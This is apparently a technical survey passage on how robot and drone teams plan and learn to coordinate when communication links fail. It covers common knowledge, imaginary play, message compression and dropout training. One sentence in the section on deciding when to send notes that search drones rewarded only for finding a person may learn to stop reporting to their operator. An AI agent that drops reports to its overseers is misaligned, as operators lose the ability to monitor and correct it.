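Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define it in levels. Write $E\varphi$ for "everyone in the group knows $\varphi$". Then $E^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge requires every level at once:

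$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Suppose two rescue robots have to lift a stretcher at the same moment, because the patient will fall if only one lifts. They have no plan yet, and their link sometimes loses messages. Robot A sends "lift at 10:20". A has no confirmation that B received this, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then has no confirmation that the acknowledgement arrived, and might end up lifting alone. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A has no confirmation that this last message arrived.

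More messages never remove the doubt. Suppose some exchange were enough, and take the shortest one that works. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender must lift either way. The other robot has to lift whenever the sender does, so it must lift even if the last message never came. The exchange would therefore work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest. The robots could lift together only if they had planned to do so without exchanging any messages, and they had no such plan.

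This is the coordinated attack problem, usually told about two generals on opposite hills. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* sets out the general argument as two theorems. The first is that when delivery is uncertain, a message's arrival can never become common knowledge. The second is that whenever the generals attack together, the attack must be common knowledge between them.

The result rules out certainty, but high probability may be enough. If A sends five copies of its message and then lifts regardless, B lifts on receiving any copy, and the link loses each copy independently with a one-in-ten chance, A will lift alone about once in 100,000 attempts. Copies sent in quick succession give much less protection on a bursty link, because one outage can block all five. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker kinds of shared knowledge, which suit actions that need to happen within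 a bounded time of each other or just eventually. Many practical systems can attain these, including those where messages are delayed but still arrive.

Agents can also have common knowledge before they start. According to Halpern and Moses, membership of a community can provide it, as when all licensed drivers know what a red light means. For a team of robots, the equivalent is whatever engineers load into every robot before launch. If both robots leave the base with accurate clocks and "lift at 10:20" in their plans, they don't need the link to coordinate the lift.

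### Imaginary play

In *Planning Not to Talk*, Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022) give every agent the same joint policy from the start and calculate how well it will work when the link fails. In their main example, two robots must each reach a target without coming too close to each other. Rough terrain leaves only two routes, both through narrow valleys. The lower valley is shorter, but if both robots use it they have to take turns. The upper valley runs beside a lake, and the whole team fails if either robot falls in.

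Each robot observes only its own position. At every step it stays put or moves left, right, up or down, and with probability 0.05 it slips to a different neighbouring cell. The team's score is the probability that both robots reach their targets without colliding or falling into the lake.

While the link works, the robots share their positions at every step and draw a joint action from the policy. When it fails, each robot begins what Karabag and colleagues call imaginary play:

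1. It takes its teammate's last known position and action, and uses a model of how robots move to draw a likely next position.
2. It draws a joint action from the shared policy, using its own true position and the imagined position of its teammate.
3. It carries out its own part of that action.
4. It moves the imaginary teammate forward according to the other part, and repeats the process.

When contact returns, the robots replace the estimated positions with real ones. When no model of their teammates' movements is available, robots can use learned predictors in a similar way.

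An imaginary teammate can drift away from the real one. The real robot may have slipped when the imaginary one didn't, or a random choice in the policy may have come out differently. Whether the drift matters depends on the policy. A robot waiting for its turn in the lower valley needs the other robot's exact position, while one with the upper valley to itself hardly needs it.

### Total correlation and what it guarantees

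Karabag and colleagues measure this dependence with total correlation. Let $X^i$ be the random path of agent $i$ when the team has full communication, and let $X$ be the joint path of the whole team. $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable something is. The total correlation of policy $\pi$ is

$$C_\pi = \sum_{i=1}^{N} H(X^i) - H(X).$$

It is a single number, unrelated to the communication matrix $C$. It equals zero when the agents' paths are independent and grows as the paths become more dependent on each other.

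Suppose that, in a simplified version of the valley task, two robots only have to take different valleys, and they decide who goes where by tossing one coin and sharing the result over the link. Each robot's path, taken alone, is as unpredictable as a coin toss, with an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The joint path depends on the same toss, so its entropy is also 0.69, and the total correlation is $0.69 + 0.69 - 0.69 = 0.69$. Without the link, each robot simulates its own toss, and half the time they end up in the same valley. A policy that always sends the same robot through the upper valley has a total correlation of zero and works just as well without the link as with it, because the plan already fixes which valley each robot takes.

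During imaginary play from the first step, each agent's own path keeps the probabilities it had with full communication, but the paths become independent of one another. The total correlation is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the team's paths with full communication and its paths in silence. A small divergence limits how much the probability of any outcome can change. If $v_{\text{full}}$ is the probability of success with full communication and $v_{\text{img}}$ is the probability under imaginary play, then

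$$v_{\text{img}} \geq v_{\text{full}} - \sqrt{1 - e^{-C_\pi}}.$$

When communication fails independently at each step with probability $q$, the guarantee improves to

$$v_{\text{int}} \geq v_{\text{full}} - \sqrt{1 - e^{-qC_\pi}},$$

where $v_{\text{int}}$ is the probability of success with this intermittent communication. For a team that succeeds 95% of the time with a perfect link, the two formulas give these minimum probabilities of success:

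| Total correlation | Total silence | Communication fails at 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0.34 |

The guarantee weakens quickly as total correlation rises. A total correlation of 0.05, less than a tenth of what the shared coin toss produces, lowers the guarantee for total silence by 22 percentage points. Above about 2.33, the formula for total silence gives no guarantee.

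The real loss is often much smaller. In the coin example, the guarantee is 0.29, but the robots succeed half the time. A low guarantee therefore doesn't show that a policy will fail.

Karabag and colleagues prove a second guarantee for intermittent communication, and engineers can use whichever is higher. If $m$ is the mean number of steps until the team either succeeds or can no longer do so, then

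$$v_{\text{int}} \geq v_{\text{full}} (1-q)^{m/v_{\text{full}}}.$$

This bound comes from the chance that a successful run finishes without losing communication at any step, so it does not depend on total correlation. It is useful for short missions with reliable links. With $v_{\text{full}} = 0.95$ and a mean of 20 steps, it guarantees a success probability of 0.77 when communication fails at 1% of steps, but less than 0.01 when it fails at 20%.

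The formulas with $q$ assume that messages are lost independently, which isn't true of the bursty links described earlier. For those links, engineers can use the formula for total silence, because the divergence result behind it holds for any fixed sequence of outages. A related result covers a link that fails permanently at a moment that depends on what the agents have done, such as when one drives behind a mountain.

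All these guarantees rest on assumptions that a real team may break:

- Each agent's movement depends only on its own state and action. This fails when two robots carry the same stretcher, or when the downwash from one drone pushes another off course.
- Every agent has the correct model of how its teammates move. An unexpected headwind would make each drone imagine the others further ahead than they are.
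- Each agent observes its own state exactly. Jamming that blocks satellite positioning as well as the radio can take that away.
- At each step the link works for everyone or for no one, and all the agents can tell which. With separate lossy links, one robot may receive an update while the other doesn't, and the argument about the stretcher shows that they can't always settle which of these happened.

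Another reason the search for the walker doesn't fit this model is that the model's agents have only their own states and chosen actions to communicate. A drone can estimate where its teammates are by simulating them, but it can't learn this way that one of them has found a footprint.

### Computing a minimum-dependency policy

Since total correlation depends on the policy, a planner can look for a policy that keeps it low. Karabag and colleagues call the result a minimum-dependency policy. They maximise

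$$v_{\text{full}} - \delta m - \beta \bar{C}_\pi,$$

where $\delta$ and $\beta$ set how much weight to give to short missions and to independence. $\bar{C}_\pi$ is an upper bound on total correlation. The planner needs it because there is no closed formula for the entropy of a single agent's path when that path also depends on teammates.

The unknowns in the calculation are occupancy measures. For each joint state $s$ and joint action $a$, $x_{s,a}$ is the expected number of times the team takes that action in that state. The probability of success and the mission length are linear in these numbers, which makes them easy to handle. The entropy terms are harder, because one is concave and the others are convex, so an ordinary solver might not find the optimum. The planner replaces the convex part with a straight-line approximation at the current solution, solves the easier problem that results,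 and repeats. This leads to a local optimum, though a better policy may exist elsewhere. The policy then comes from the proportions:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{x_{s,a}}{\sum_b x_{s,b}}.$$

In the tests, the baseline policy maximised the probability of success assuming that the link would always work. It sent both robots through the lower valley, taking turns. The minimum-dependency policy, computed with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.4$, sent one robot through each valley.

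| | Total correlation | Success with full communication | Success in total silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 13.817 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Minimum-dependency policy | 2.44 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Karabag and colleagues give two incompatible figures for the fall in total correlation in this two-robot experiment. In the abstract they put the new value at one fifth of the baseline's, but in the results they call it three orders of magnitude smaller. The values printed on their graph, 2.44 and 13.817, differ by a factor of 5.7, so "one fifth" is roughly right and "three orders of magnitude" is a mistake.

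The experiment also shows why measuring the value of communication requires comparing the best policy for each condition. The best team that shares information succeeds 99% of the time, and a policy different from the baseline succeeds 97% of the time without communication, so communication adds only about two percentage points in this task. The baseline alone would make the task appear to depend heavily on the link, because its success rate falls by 17 points without communication, but most of that loss came from its choice of route.

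The formula would not have predicted such a good result. With a total correlation of 2.44, it guarantees the minimum-dependency policy a success rate of only about 0.01 in total silence. The printed 2.44 may be the upper bound $\bar{C}_\pi$, in which case the true guarantee is somewhat better, but 0.01 is very far below the 0.97 the policy achieved. Total correlation seems more useful for finding policies that can survive silence than for predicting how often they will succeed. To predict that, engineers should simulate the policy with the link cut.

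The calculation also grows quickly as robots are added. The two-robot problem had 15,625 variables, or 125 squared, because each robot has 125 combinations of position and action. On the same map, a third robot would raise the number to nearly two million.

Sometimes the link can serve only part of the team at once. In *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions*, Soudijani and Dimitrova consider a team of $N$ agents of which only $K$ may exchange detailed information at each step. In their example, three robots have a choice of targets, and only two may communicate at a time. If two of them swap places at the top of the map, they need to talk only to each other. If both head for the bottom, all three need to talk at once, so a good plan avoids sending both there.

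Soudijani and Dimitrova compute the movements together with a communication policy that chooses which agents communicate at each step. The method considers only movements that are optimal when communication is unrestricted, and looks for a pair of policies that exceeds the communication limit by as little as possible. Agents left out of the exchange use imaginary play. The communication policy relies on public information, such as which region each robot is in, and the method assumes that this information always gets through. The method therefore suits a link with limited capacity better than a denied one.

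### When actions affect future contact

So far, the planner has taken the pattern of outages as given, but a drone in a gully can often climb to regain contact. Climbing uses battery and interrupts the search, and its value depends on what the drone has to report and what it might hear.

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) adds this choice to the Dec-POMDP. In the resulting semi-decentralised model, the SDec-POMDP, each agent $i$ has a clock $\tau_i$, the time until it can next share information. The distribution of $\tau_i$ can depend on the state and on the team's actions, so moving to higher ground can bring contact sooner. When $\tau_i > 0$, the agent chooses its action from its own memory. When $\tau_i = 0$, it pools its entire history of actions and observations with every other agent in contact on a shared "blackboard", and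 a common policy chooses actions for all of them.

The two ideal teams are special cases of this model. If every clock is always at zero, the team shares everything, and if no clock ever reaches zero, the result is an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Al-Husseini and colleagues show that the model can also represent messages with a fixed delay and messages that carry a penalty for sending. The problem is still NEXP-complete with these additions.

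The exact algorithm, RS-SDA\*, builds a policy one decision at a time. For each unfinished policy, it estimates the best return any completed version could achieve. The estimate weights the value of acting together by the chance of contact and the value of acting apart by the chance of no contact. The algorithm extends the policy with the highest estimate. Because the estimates are never too low, once a finished policy has the highest estimate, no other policy can beat it. The algorithm also merges histories when the differences between them don't affect what the agents should do next.

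Al-Husseini and colleagues tested it on small two-agent tasks and reported the optimal return for each ideal team. The last column below shows what share of the gap between those teams' returns the semi-decentralised agents closed.

| Task | Steps | No sharing | Semi-decentralised | Full sharing | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 | 43% |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
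| Box pushing | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 100% |
| Mars, contact near survey sites | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 0% |
| Mars, contact near drill sites | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | over 99% |
| Medical evacuation | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 91% |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |

In Tiger, two agents listen at a pair of doors to work out which one hides a tiger, and each gets the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Sharing everything they hear quadruples the return. In Firefighting and Box pushing, full sharing adds only about 1%.

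The two Mars rows show how much the place of contact matters. Two rovers work on two survey sites, where a single rover can take a sample, and two drill sites, where both rovers must drill at the same time. The rovers did almost as well as if they had shared everything when they could communicate near the drill sites, but no better than a team that never communicated when they could do so near the survey sites. This is probably because the rovers have to meet at the drill sites anyway, while meeting at a survey site wastes one rover's time. For a rescue team with one portable relay, this suggests putting it where the drones' work will bring them together.

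In the evacuation task, a medical aircraft and a ship must collect a patient together and deliver them to a hospital. They can share information only when one has arrived at a site and the other is one cell away. Communication added almost nothing to the return in six-step missions but doubled it in seven-step missions. The scoring may explain the difference. A joint pickup earns 5 points and each step deducts 0.3, so a team that collects the patient in a six-step mission scores about 3.2, and all three teams scored close to that. A seventh step seems to make delivery possible, but only for a pair that can time its actions well. Testing on a shortened version of a mission can therefore miss most of the value of communication.

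These are exact answers to very small problems. Every test had two agents, and the longest mission in the results lasted ten steps. The evacuation task has 512 states on a four-by-four grid, and at eight steps the semi-decentralised calculation ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory. The model also assumes that agents in contact share their full histories instantly and without errors, but an acoustic modem couldn't send a full history that way after a long outage.

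Planning for four drones on a real hillside is far too large a problem for this method. Engineers could still apply it to a coarse model with two drones, a few large map squares and time steps of several minutes. This would show which information is worth a detour to share and roughly where the drones should meet. The engineers would then have to train policies for the full task and check in simulation that the coarse model had not left out whatever makes communication valuable.

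## Training agents to send less and to tolerate lost messages

Agents are usually trained on a simulated link that never fails, and a team trained this way can perform far worse on a real one. Hu and colleagues measured this effect in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which each agent controls one unit. They trained teams with every message arriving, then ran 1,000 test battles per team with 90% of messages lost. The effect depended heavily on the task. In a battle called corridor, a six-agent team's win rate fell from 57.9% to 13.5%. The win rate of a five-agent team facing six opponents fell from 39.3% to 8.8%, while that of an eight-agent team fell only from 81.8% to 74.3%.

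Lost messages cause trouble partly because training adjusts a neural network only on the inputs it receives. If no message goes missing during training, the network's response to a gap is left untrained. The policy also learns to depend on its messages. A drone might be able to work out a teammate's position from its own camera, but training does little to develop that skill if an exact position arrives every second.

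HearSee showed how replacing missing observations with zeros can mislead a policy. Hu and colleagues' network left lost messages out of its calculation, so it never received a false position, but the six agents in the corridor scenario still lost most of their battles. The test can't show whether they lost because they lacked the information in those messages or because the shorter list of messages was unfamiliar input.

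Engineers can train agents to need fewer messages, which reduces traffic on a weak link. They can also train agents to keep working when messages are lost, though the two aims can conflict.

### Deciding when to send

In early systems, every agent broadcast at every step. IC3Net (2019) gives each agent a learned gate that controls whether it sends. SchedNet (2019) deals with crowded channels by letting only some agents transmit at each step, and it learns which ones to select. Gated-ACML (2020) estimates how much a message would improve the expected return and withholds the message if the gain is below a threshold.

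A gate reduces communication only if the agents have a reason to close it. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* that IC3Net's gate stayed open in their cooperative tasks. A designer can subtract a small penalty from the agents' reward each time they send a message, but the size of the penalty then determines which information the team does without. If the search drones are rewarded only for finding the walker, they may also learn to stop reporting to the operator, because the operator's oversight adds nothing to their reward.

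In temporal message control (2020), an agent sends a message only when it differs enough from the last one it sent, and receivers keep using the old message until a new one arrives. A drone that flies 600-metre strips at ten metres per second changes course about once a minute, so it could send one report a minute instead of 60.

Sending fewer reports makes each one more important. Suppose the link loses one message in ten at random. If the drone reports every second, a teammate has a one in a thousand chance of missing all of the first three reports after a turn. If the drone reports only its turns, the teammate misses one turn in ten and has the wrong heading for a minute. Sending each update three times would help on this link, but much less on one that loses messages in bursts.

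Ding, Lyu and colleagues, in *Communication-efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Spatiotemporal Information Hub*, reduced traffic by routing communication through a central hub. In their method, MATCH, the hub combines the agents' observations with its own recent estimates to reconstruct the whole situation. Each agent also sends a query, and the hub's answer gives more weight to whatever is near that agent. On a difficult StarCraft map, MATCH transmitted 12.9 times less data than one competing method and 9.8 times less than another, MASIA. On two other maps, its win rate was nearly the same under light, medium and heavy message loss. MASIA, which relies on receiving every agent's observations, did much worse when messages were lost. Temporal message control was less affected than MASIA because its agents could use stored messages.

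How much a hub reduces the number of transmissions depends partly on the radio. Ding and colleagues count each sender-receiver pair as a separate communication, so ten agents that all send to one another need 90 messages a step. On a shared radio channel, one broadcast can reach every teammate in range, so the same exchange takes ten transmissions. A hub would need about 20, one report from each agent and one reply to each.

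Ding and colleagues point out that if a hub fails, the agents could continue on their own observations. But if the hub is with the operator and a ridge blocks its signal, four drones that could have reached one another directly all lose their teammates' information at once.

### Smaller messages

Many systems use one internal vector both as the policy's summary of the situation and as the message to teammates. Cutting the message to four numbers then leaves the policy with only four numbers as well. Canesse and colleagues designed SLIM (Subdivided Lightweight Inter-agent Messaging) to separate the two. At each step, an agent does the following:

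1. An encoder turns its observation $o$ into an internal vector $\tilde{o}$.
2. A second encoder compresses $\tilde{o}$ into a message of $d$ numbers, which the agent broadcasts.
3. The agent stores everyone's messages in a cache that goes back to the start of the episode. An attention network, which weights each message by its relevance, condenses the cache into a vector $\tilde{m}$. It also takes in who sent each message and when.
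4. The policy chooses an action from $\tilde{o}$ and $\tilde{m}$ together.

The policy receives all of $\tilde{o}$, however small $d$ is. The agents also act on messages in the same step they are sent, whereas TarMAC, an earlier method with a separate message pathway, delivers them one step later.

To compare methods fairly, Canesse and colleagues set a bandwidth budget $\beta$:

$$\sigma \times k \times d \leq \beta.$$

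Here $\sigma$ is the share of the team that each agent sends to, $k$ is the number of rounds of messages per step, and $d$ is the number of values in each message. With a fixed budget, an agent that sends to half the team can use messages twice as long as one that sends to the whole team. The underwater vehicles described earlier had an average of 250 bits each per step. If each vehicle broadcasts once per step at 32 bits per value, a budget of 4 needs 128 bits, which is well within that average, but a budget of 8 needs 256 bits, which slightly exceeds it.

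With a large bandwidth budget of 64, SLIM matched or beat all four competing methods on every task. In one task, Predator-Prey, agents with short sight look for a stationary target on a grid, much like searchers looking for a walker who stays put. In the medium version, SLIM's agents took an average of 12.57 steps with a budget of 64 and 13.1 with a budget of 8, so an eightfold cut in bandwidth added about half a step. Even with the smaller budget, they were faster than the best competitor, CommFormer, which took 14.06 steps with a budget of 64.

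At the smallest communication budgets, SLIM's performance dropped slightly in Traffic Junction, where cars that can't see one another have to cross an intersection. Most other methods' performance dropped much more as the budget shrank, although TarMAC's was fairly steady in a navigation task. When Canesse and colleagues raised the number of agents in that task from 4 to 20, SLIM's reward was 0.95 and TarMAC's was 0.02.

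The cache also helped, except at very low budgets in Predator-Prey. In medium Predator-Prey, agents with a budget of 8 took 13.1 steps with the cache and 14.3 without it, probably because old reports of empty ground remain useful when the target doesn't move.

Every message arrived in these tests, and Canesse and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ does not account for packet loss or delay. The cache might help during an outage, since old messages stay available. But drones that lose contact at different times would build up different caches, and SLIM's attention network was trained only on complete caches.

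A designer can also compress messages after an agent has produced them. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, used the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool in signal processing. It rewrites a message of $d$ numbers, $v_1$ to $v_d$, as the strengths $V_f$ of $d$ cosine waves, numbered from $f = 0$:

$$V_f = 2\sum_{j=1}^{d} v_j \cos\left(\frac{\pi f \, (j - \tfrac{1}{2})}{d}\right).$$

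The sender transmits only some of the transformed values $V_f$, and the receiver reverses the transform to get an approximate copy of the message. Messages in these experiments had ten numbers, so 40% compression left six. Agents could still learn with compressed messages, but their performance fell as compression increased. To make messages more useful, Pina and colleagues trained a second network to predict each agent's next observation from earlier observations and messages. Messages that improved the prediction lowered the training loss. Their channel is "lossy" in that compression discards detail, so the results don't show what happens when whole messages are lost.

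Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, combined a learned gate with vector quantisation, which replaces a message with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The sender transmits only the entry's number, which takes eight bits for a codebook of 256 entries. They reported 71.4% less bandwidth use and performance 181.8% better than without communication.

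### Message dropout

The simplest way to prepare a policy for missing messages is to remove some during training. Kim, Cho and Sung (2019), in *Message-Dropout*, did this as follows:

1. The agents act in the simulator with a working link. Each one stores its observation, the messages it received, its action and reward, and the observation and messages that came next.
2. Whenever training draws one of these records, it makes a separate random choice for each teammate. With probability $p$, it replaces that teammate's entire message with zeros. The gaps are the same before and after the action. The agent's own observation always stays.
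3. Training then adjusts the network to estimate the return of each action from what remains.
4. After training, the agent uses every message that arrives, but multiplies the weights on its message inputs by $1-p$.

The last step corrects for messages being present in only a share $1-p$ of the training examples. Without it, if every message arrived, messages would have more influence on average than they had in training. This correction assumes a reliable link. If the real link already loses messages at rate $p$, their average influence matches training without any correction, and the multiplication makes it too weak. For a link with an expected loss rate $q$, multiplying by $(1-p)/(1-q)$ instead would keep the average the same as in training.

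Kim and colleagues tested the method in a pursuit game, where six or eight agents must surround two evaders on a grid. Even on a perfect link, the agents caught the most evaders when trained with a dropout rate of about 0.2 to 0.3. With many teammates, incoming messages can outweigh an agent's own observation, and dropout counteracts this. With eight agents, training with messages but no dropout did worse than training without messages.

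The experimenters then broke links after training. When half the links were broken, the dropout team beat both the team with ordinary training and a team that had never communicated. The team that had never communicated did best when all the links were broken, perhaps because the dropout team had had almost no practice at working alone. At a dropout rate of 0.2, an agent with five teammates loses all five messages in only one training example in 3,125. At a rate of 0.5, it loses all five in one example in 32.

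Dropout trains the network to handle zeros, but a zero can still mean either a missing message or a real value, as in HearSee. Suppose another drone is at the centre of the map, with coordinates (0, 0), in 1% of messages, and training replaces 20% of all messages with zeros. About 96% of the zeros then stand for missing messages. The network will learn to treat zeros as missing messages, and may misjudge a drone that is at the centre.

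The ambiguity can be removed by giving the network a flag for each teammate, an extra input set to 1 if the message arrived and 0 if it didn't. The network can then learn a different response to each case. A second extra input could give the time since the last message, which limits how far the teammate can have moved. The method of Kim and colleagues replaces missing messages with zeros but doesn't include a flag. A flag is useful only if training includes losses, because otherwise it is always 1 and the network can't learn how to respond to a 0.

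Message dropout suits reports from teammates better than orders from an operator. Blanking orders during training would teach the policy to act without them, and the factor $1-p$ would weaken the orders that did arrive. It seems safer to handle an order to stop in separate code that overrides the policy.

### Treating lost and delivered messages differently

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* builds on message dropout. During training, a model of the link labels each message as delivered ($\iota^{ji} = 1$) or lost ($\iota^{ji} = 0$). The method rewards agents for basing their actions on delivered messages and penalises any relation between their actions and lost messages.

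It measures the relation with mutual information:

$$I(m^{ji}; a^i) = H(a^i) - H(a^i \mid m^{ji}).$$

This measures how much knowing agent $j$'s message reduces uncertainty about agent $i$'s action. If a drone turns left or right equally often and a teammate's message always determines which way it turns, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The mutual information is zero if the drone ignores its messages and nothing else links them to its turns.

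Computing mutual information exactly is rarely practical, so the method trains two networks to estimate it. For delivered messages, one network learns to distinguish real pairs of messages and actions from randomly shuffled ones. The better it does this, the more closely messages and actions must be related, and its score serves as a lower bound, $I_{\text{low}}$. For lost messages, the other network predicts the action from the message's content. The average log-probability it gives to the real actions, minus the average it gives to shuffled ones, serves as an upper bound, $I_{\text{high}}$. Raising $I_{\text{low}}$ raises the minimum possible mutual information for delivered messages, and lowering $I_{\text{high}}$ lowers the maximum for lost ones.

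Both estimates then go into the team's reward, with weights $\alpha$ and $\eta$:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \left[\alpha \, \iota^{ji} I_{\text{low}}(m^{ji}; a^i) - \eta \, (1 - \iota^{ji}) \, I_{\text{high}}(m^{ji}; a^i)\right].$$

The experimenters trained this method with 20% random loss and tested it on the bursty and distance-dependent links described earlier. In Simple_Tag, a chase game, its average reward under the heaviest bursty loss was 131.4, compared with 69.8 for dropout at the same rate. The next table gives average rewards on a perfect link and then under the heaviest distance-dependent loss, with higher values being better. In Simple_Reference, each agent knows only its partner's destination, and in Simple_Adversary, a team tries to hide its target from an opponent.

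| Training | Simple_Tag | Simple_Reference | Simple_Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | 75.9 → 1.5 | 51.0 → 4.0 | −6.7 → −45.3 |
| Dropout 0.2 | 70.3 → 68.7 | 54.4 → 52.8 | −6.8 → −27.3 |
| Dropout 0.5 | 65.9 → 66.3 | 51.6 → 53.2 | −6.6 → −7.7 |
| Dropout 0.8 | 72.1 → 71.4 | 38.0 → 34.6 | −6.7 → −6.8 |
| Mutual-information method | 134.7 → 138.0 | 76.9 → 62.1 | −5.8 → −8.8 |

As in the earlier Simple_Tag results, the standard deviations in the first two games are mostly about as large as the averages, so small differences between those averages mean little.

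The new method nearly doubled the reward in Simple_Tag even on a perfect link, so much of its advantage there must come from something other than tolerance of lost messages. In Simple_Adversary, plain dropout at 0.5 or 0.8 performed slightly better than the new method under the heaviest message loss.

An ablation in Simple_Tag tested each part of the method separately. Rewarding the use of delivered messages raised the average from about 70 to 81, while penalising the relation between lost messages and the receiver's action raised it to about 120. A lost message can't influence the receiver directly, but its content can still be related to the receiver's action because both agents are in the same situation. The penalty might therefore apply to a drone that correctly works out a teammate's plan from its own camera, which is what it should do during an outage. The penalty clearly helped in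 this game, but it's hard to say why, and it might not help a search team.

### Spreading traffic across links

Teams that learn whom to communicate with can come to rely on a few links. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted messages in a nine-agent StarCraft team trained with a method called T2MAC and found that 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the traffic. Random dropout is equally likely to remove any link, so it rarely removes all the busy ones at once.

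Their method, DMAC, trains an adversary to find the links that matter most. At each step the adversary decides, for each of the 36 pairs of agents, whether to cut the link between them. Its own reward is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{\xi + \sum_t \gamma^t (w_1 r_t + w_2 n_t)},$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, $n_t$ is the number of links cut, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $\xi$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The adversary therefore does best when it hurts the team with few cuts. If cuts were free, it could simply cut everything and would learn nothing about which links are critical. The team then trains again with the adversary cutting its links, which forces it to find other ways to share information.

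After this retraining, the standard deviation of traffic across the links fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while average traffic hardly changed. On a normal link, the team's win rate rose slightly, from 81.2% to 83.7%. When a trained attacker tampered with messages, the win rate rose from 27.8% to 60.4%. The attacks used false messages, so this result is only indirect evidence that the team would survive losing its busiest link.

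Spreading traffic evenly also doesn't guarantee that a drone stays in contact, because terrain can cut all of its links at once. Engineers should therefore include training runs in which one agent loses contact with all the others.

### Choosing which losses to train on

Kummerow and Weis (2024), in *Towards Distributed Control Under Deficient Communication with Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggest several approaches, including a separate policy for each failure scenario. In their setting, agents communicate through a central controller and each is either connected or cut off, which gives 16 possible scenarios for four agents and 1,024 for ten. If four search drones communicate directly and each of the twelve one-way links between them can fail separately, there are 4,096 scenarios. Separate policies therefore make sense only for a few broad cases, such as "good link" and "no link".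 Even then, two drones may classify the situation differently and follow incompatible policies.

Training a single policy at one loss rate is simpler, but how well it works depends on the rate. In Simple_Adversary, a dropout rate of 0.2 gave the team little protection against the heaviest distance-dependent loss, while a rate of 0.5 protected it and barely reduced performance on a perfect link. In Simple_Reference, a rate of 0.8 lowered the average on a perfect link from 51.0 without dropout to 38.0.

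Whether training with dropout is worthwhile depends on how often the link will be bad. In Simple_Tag, dropout at 0.2 lowered the score by 5.6 points on a perfect link and raised it by 67.2 under the heaviest distance-dependent loss. If those averages are accurate and every mission meets one of these two conditions, training without dropout is better only when fewer than about 8% of missions meet the heavy loss.

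When engineers don't know how the link will behave, they can draw a new loss rate for each training episode. A policy with memory and missing-message flags could then learn to estimate the current rate and adjust to it. The range of rates should include complete silence, given what happened to the dropout team in the pursuit game. If engineers do know how the link will behave, they should train the agents on a model of it. In Simple_Spread, a game about covering landmarks, the mutual-information method was tested under medium distance-dependent loss. It averaged −127.6 after training with random dropout, but −98.0 after training on the same kind of loss as in the test.

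The length of outages during training matters as well as the loss rate. If messages are dropped independently with probability 0.2, only about one outage in 600 lasts five steps or more. A policy with memory trained this way would have almost no experience of the 50-step outages on the bursty link described earlier. Training should therefore also use a bursty loss model, in episodes long enough for the team to lose contact and recover.

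Teams can cope with a wide range of message loss that they never met in training, yet fail when few or no messages arrive. In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) tested MARO, which predicts missing observations and was trained only with full communication. In HearSee, its return fell from −24.4 to −35.9 when 20% of messages arrived, and to −102.6 when none did. In an example from *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four robots reached their goals without colliding when communication was down for 75% of the episode, but only one did when it was down for 95%. Tests that stop at moderate loss could miss such failures.

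A good link can also be unfamiliar to agents. In *Communication-Constrained Priors*, a team that operates without communication averaged 5.2 in Simple_Tag on a perfect link and 71.2 under the heaviest distance-dependent loss, although link quality should not have affected it. The agents may have trained without messages but received them during the tests, and done better when the link removed them.

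Retraining an existing team for bad links can also be difficult. When Hu and colleagues trained their StarCraft agents for another 10,000 steps together with modules that fill in missing messages, win rates fell to 1% or less. A longer or more careful run might have worked, but they point out that MARL already takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings, even without heavy message loss. They instead left the trained policy unchanged and gave each agent a separate module that predicts the messages it has missed.

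## Acting on missing or false messages during an outage

When a message doesn't arrive, an agent still has to choose an action. Engineers can have the agent ignore the gap, reuse the last message, rely on its memory or predict the missing message. Each option depends on stronger assumptions about the teammate than the one before. Ignoring the gap works if the agent can manage without the teammate for now, while prediction works only if a model can forecast what the teammate is doing. A message that does arrive may be false, which can do more harm than a missing one.

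### From ignoring the gap to predicting the message

Suppose the four search drones fly up and down parallel 600-metre strips at ten metres per second. Drone C falls silent ten seconds before the end of its strip, and drone A has to decide what to assume about C.

If A ignores the gap, it plans as though C didn't exist. That does little harm for a few seconds, but when A has to choose its next strip, it may choose one that C has already begun. If A reuses C's last report, it plans as though C hasn't moved since. A could also assume that C has kept flying straight. The next table gives the error in A's estimate of C's position along the strip under each assumption.

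| Time since C's last report | Error if A assumes C stayed put | Error if A assumes C flew straight on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 m | 0 m |
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 0 m |
| 30 seconds | 100 m | 400 m |
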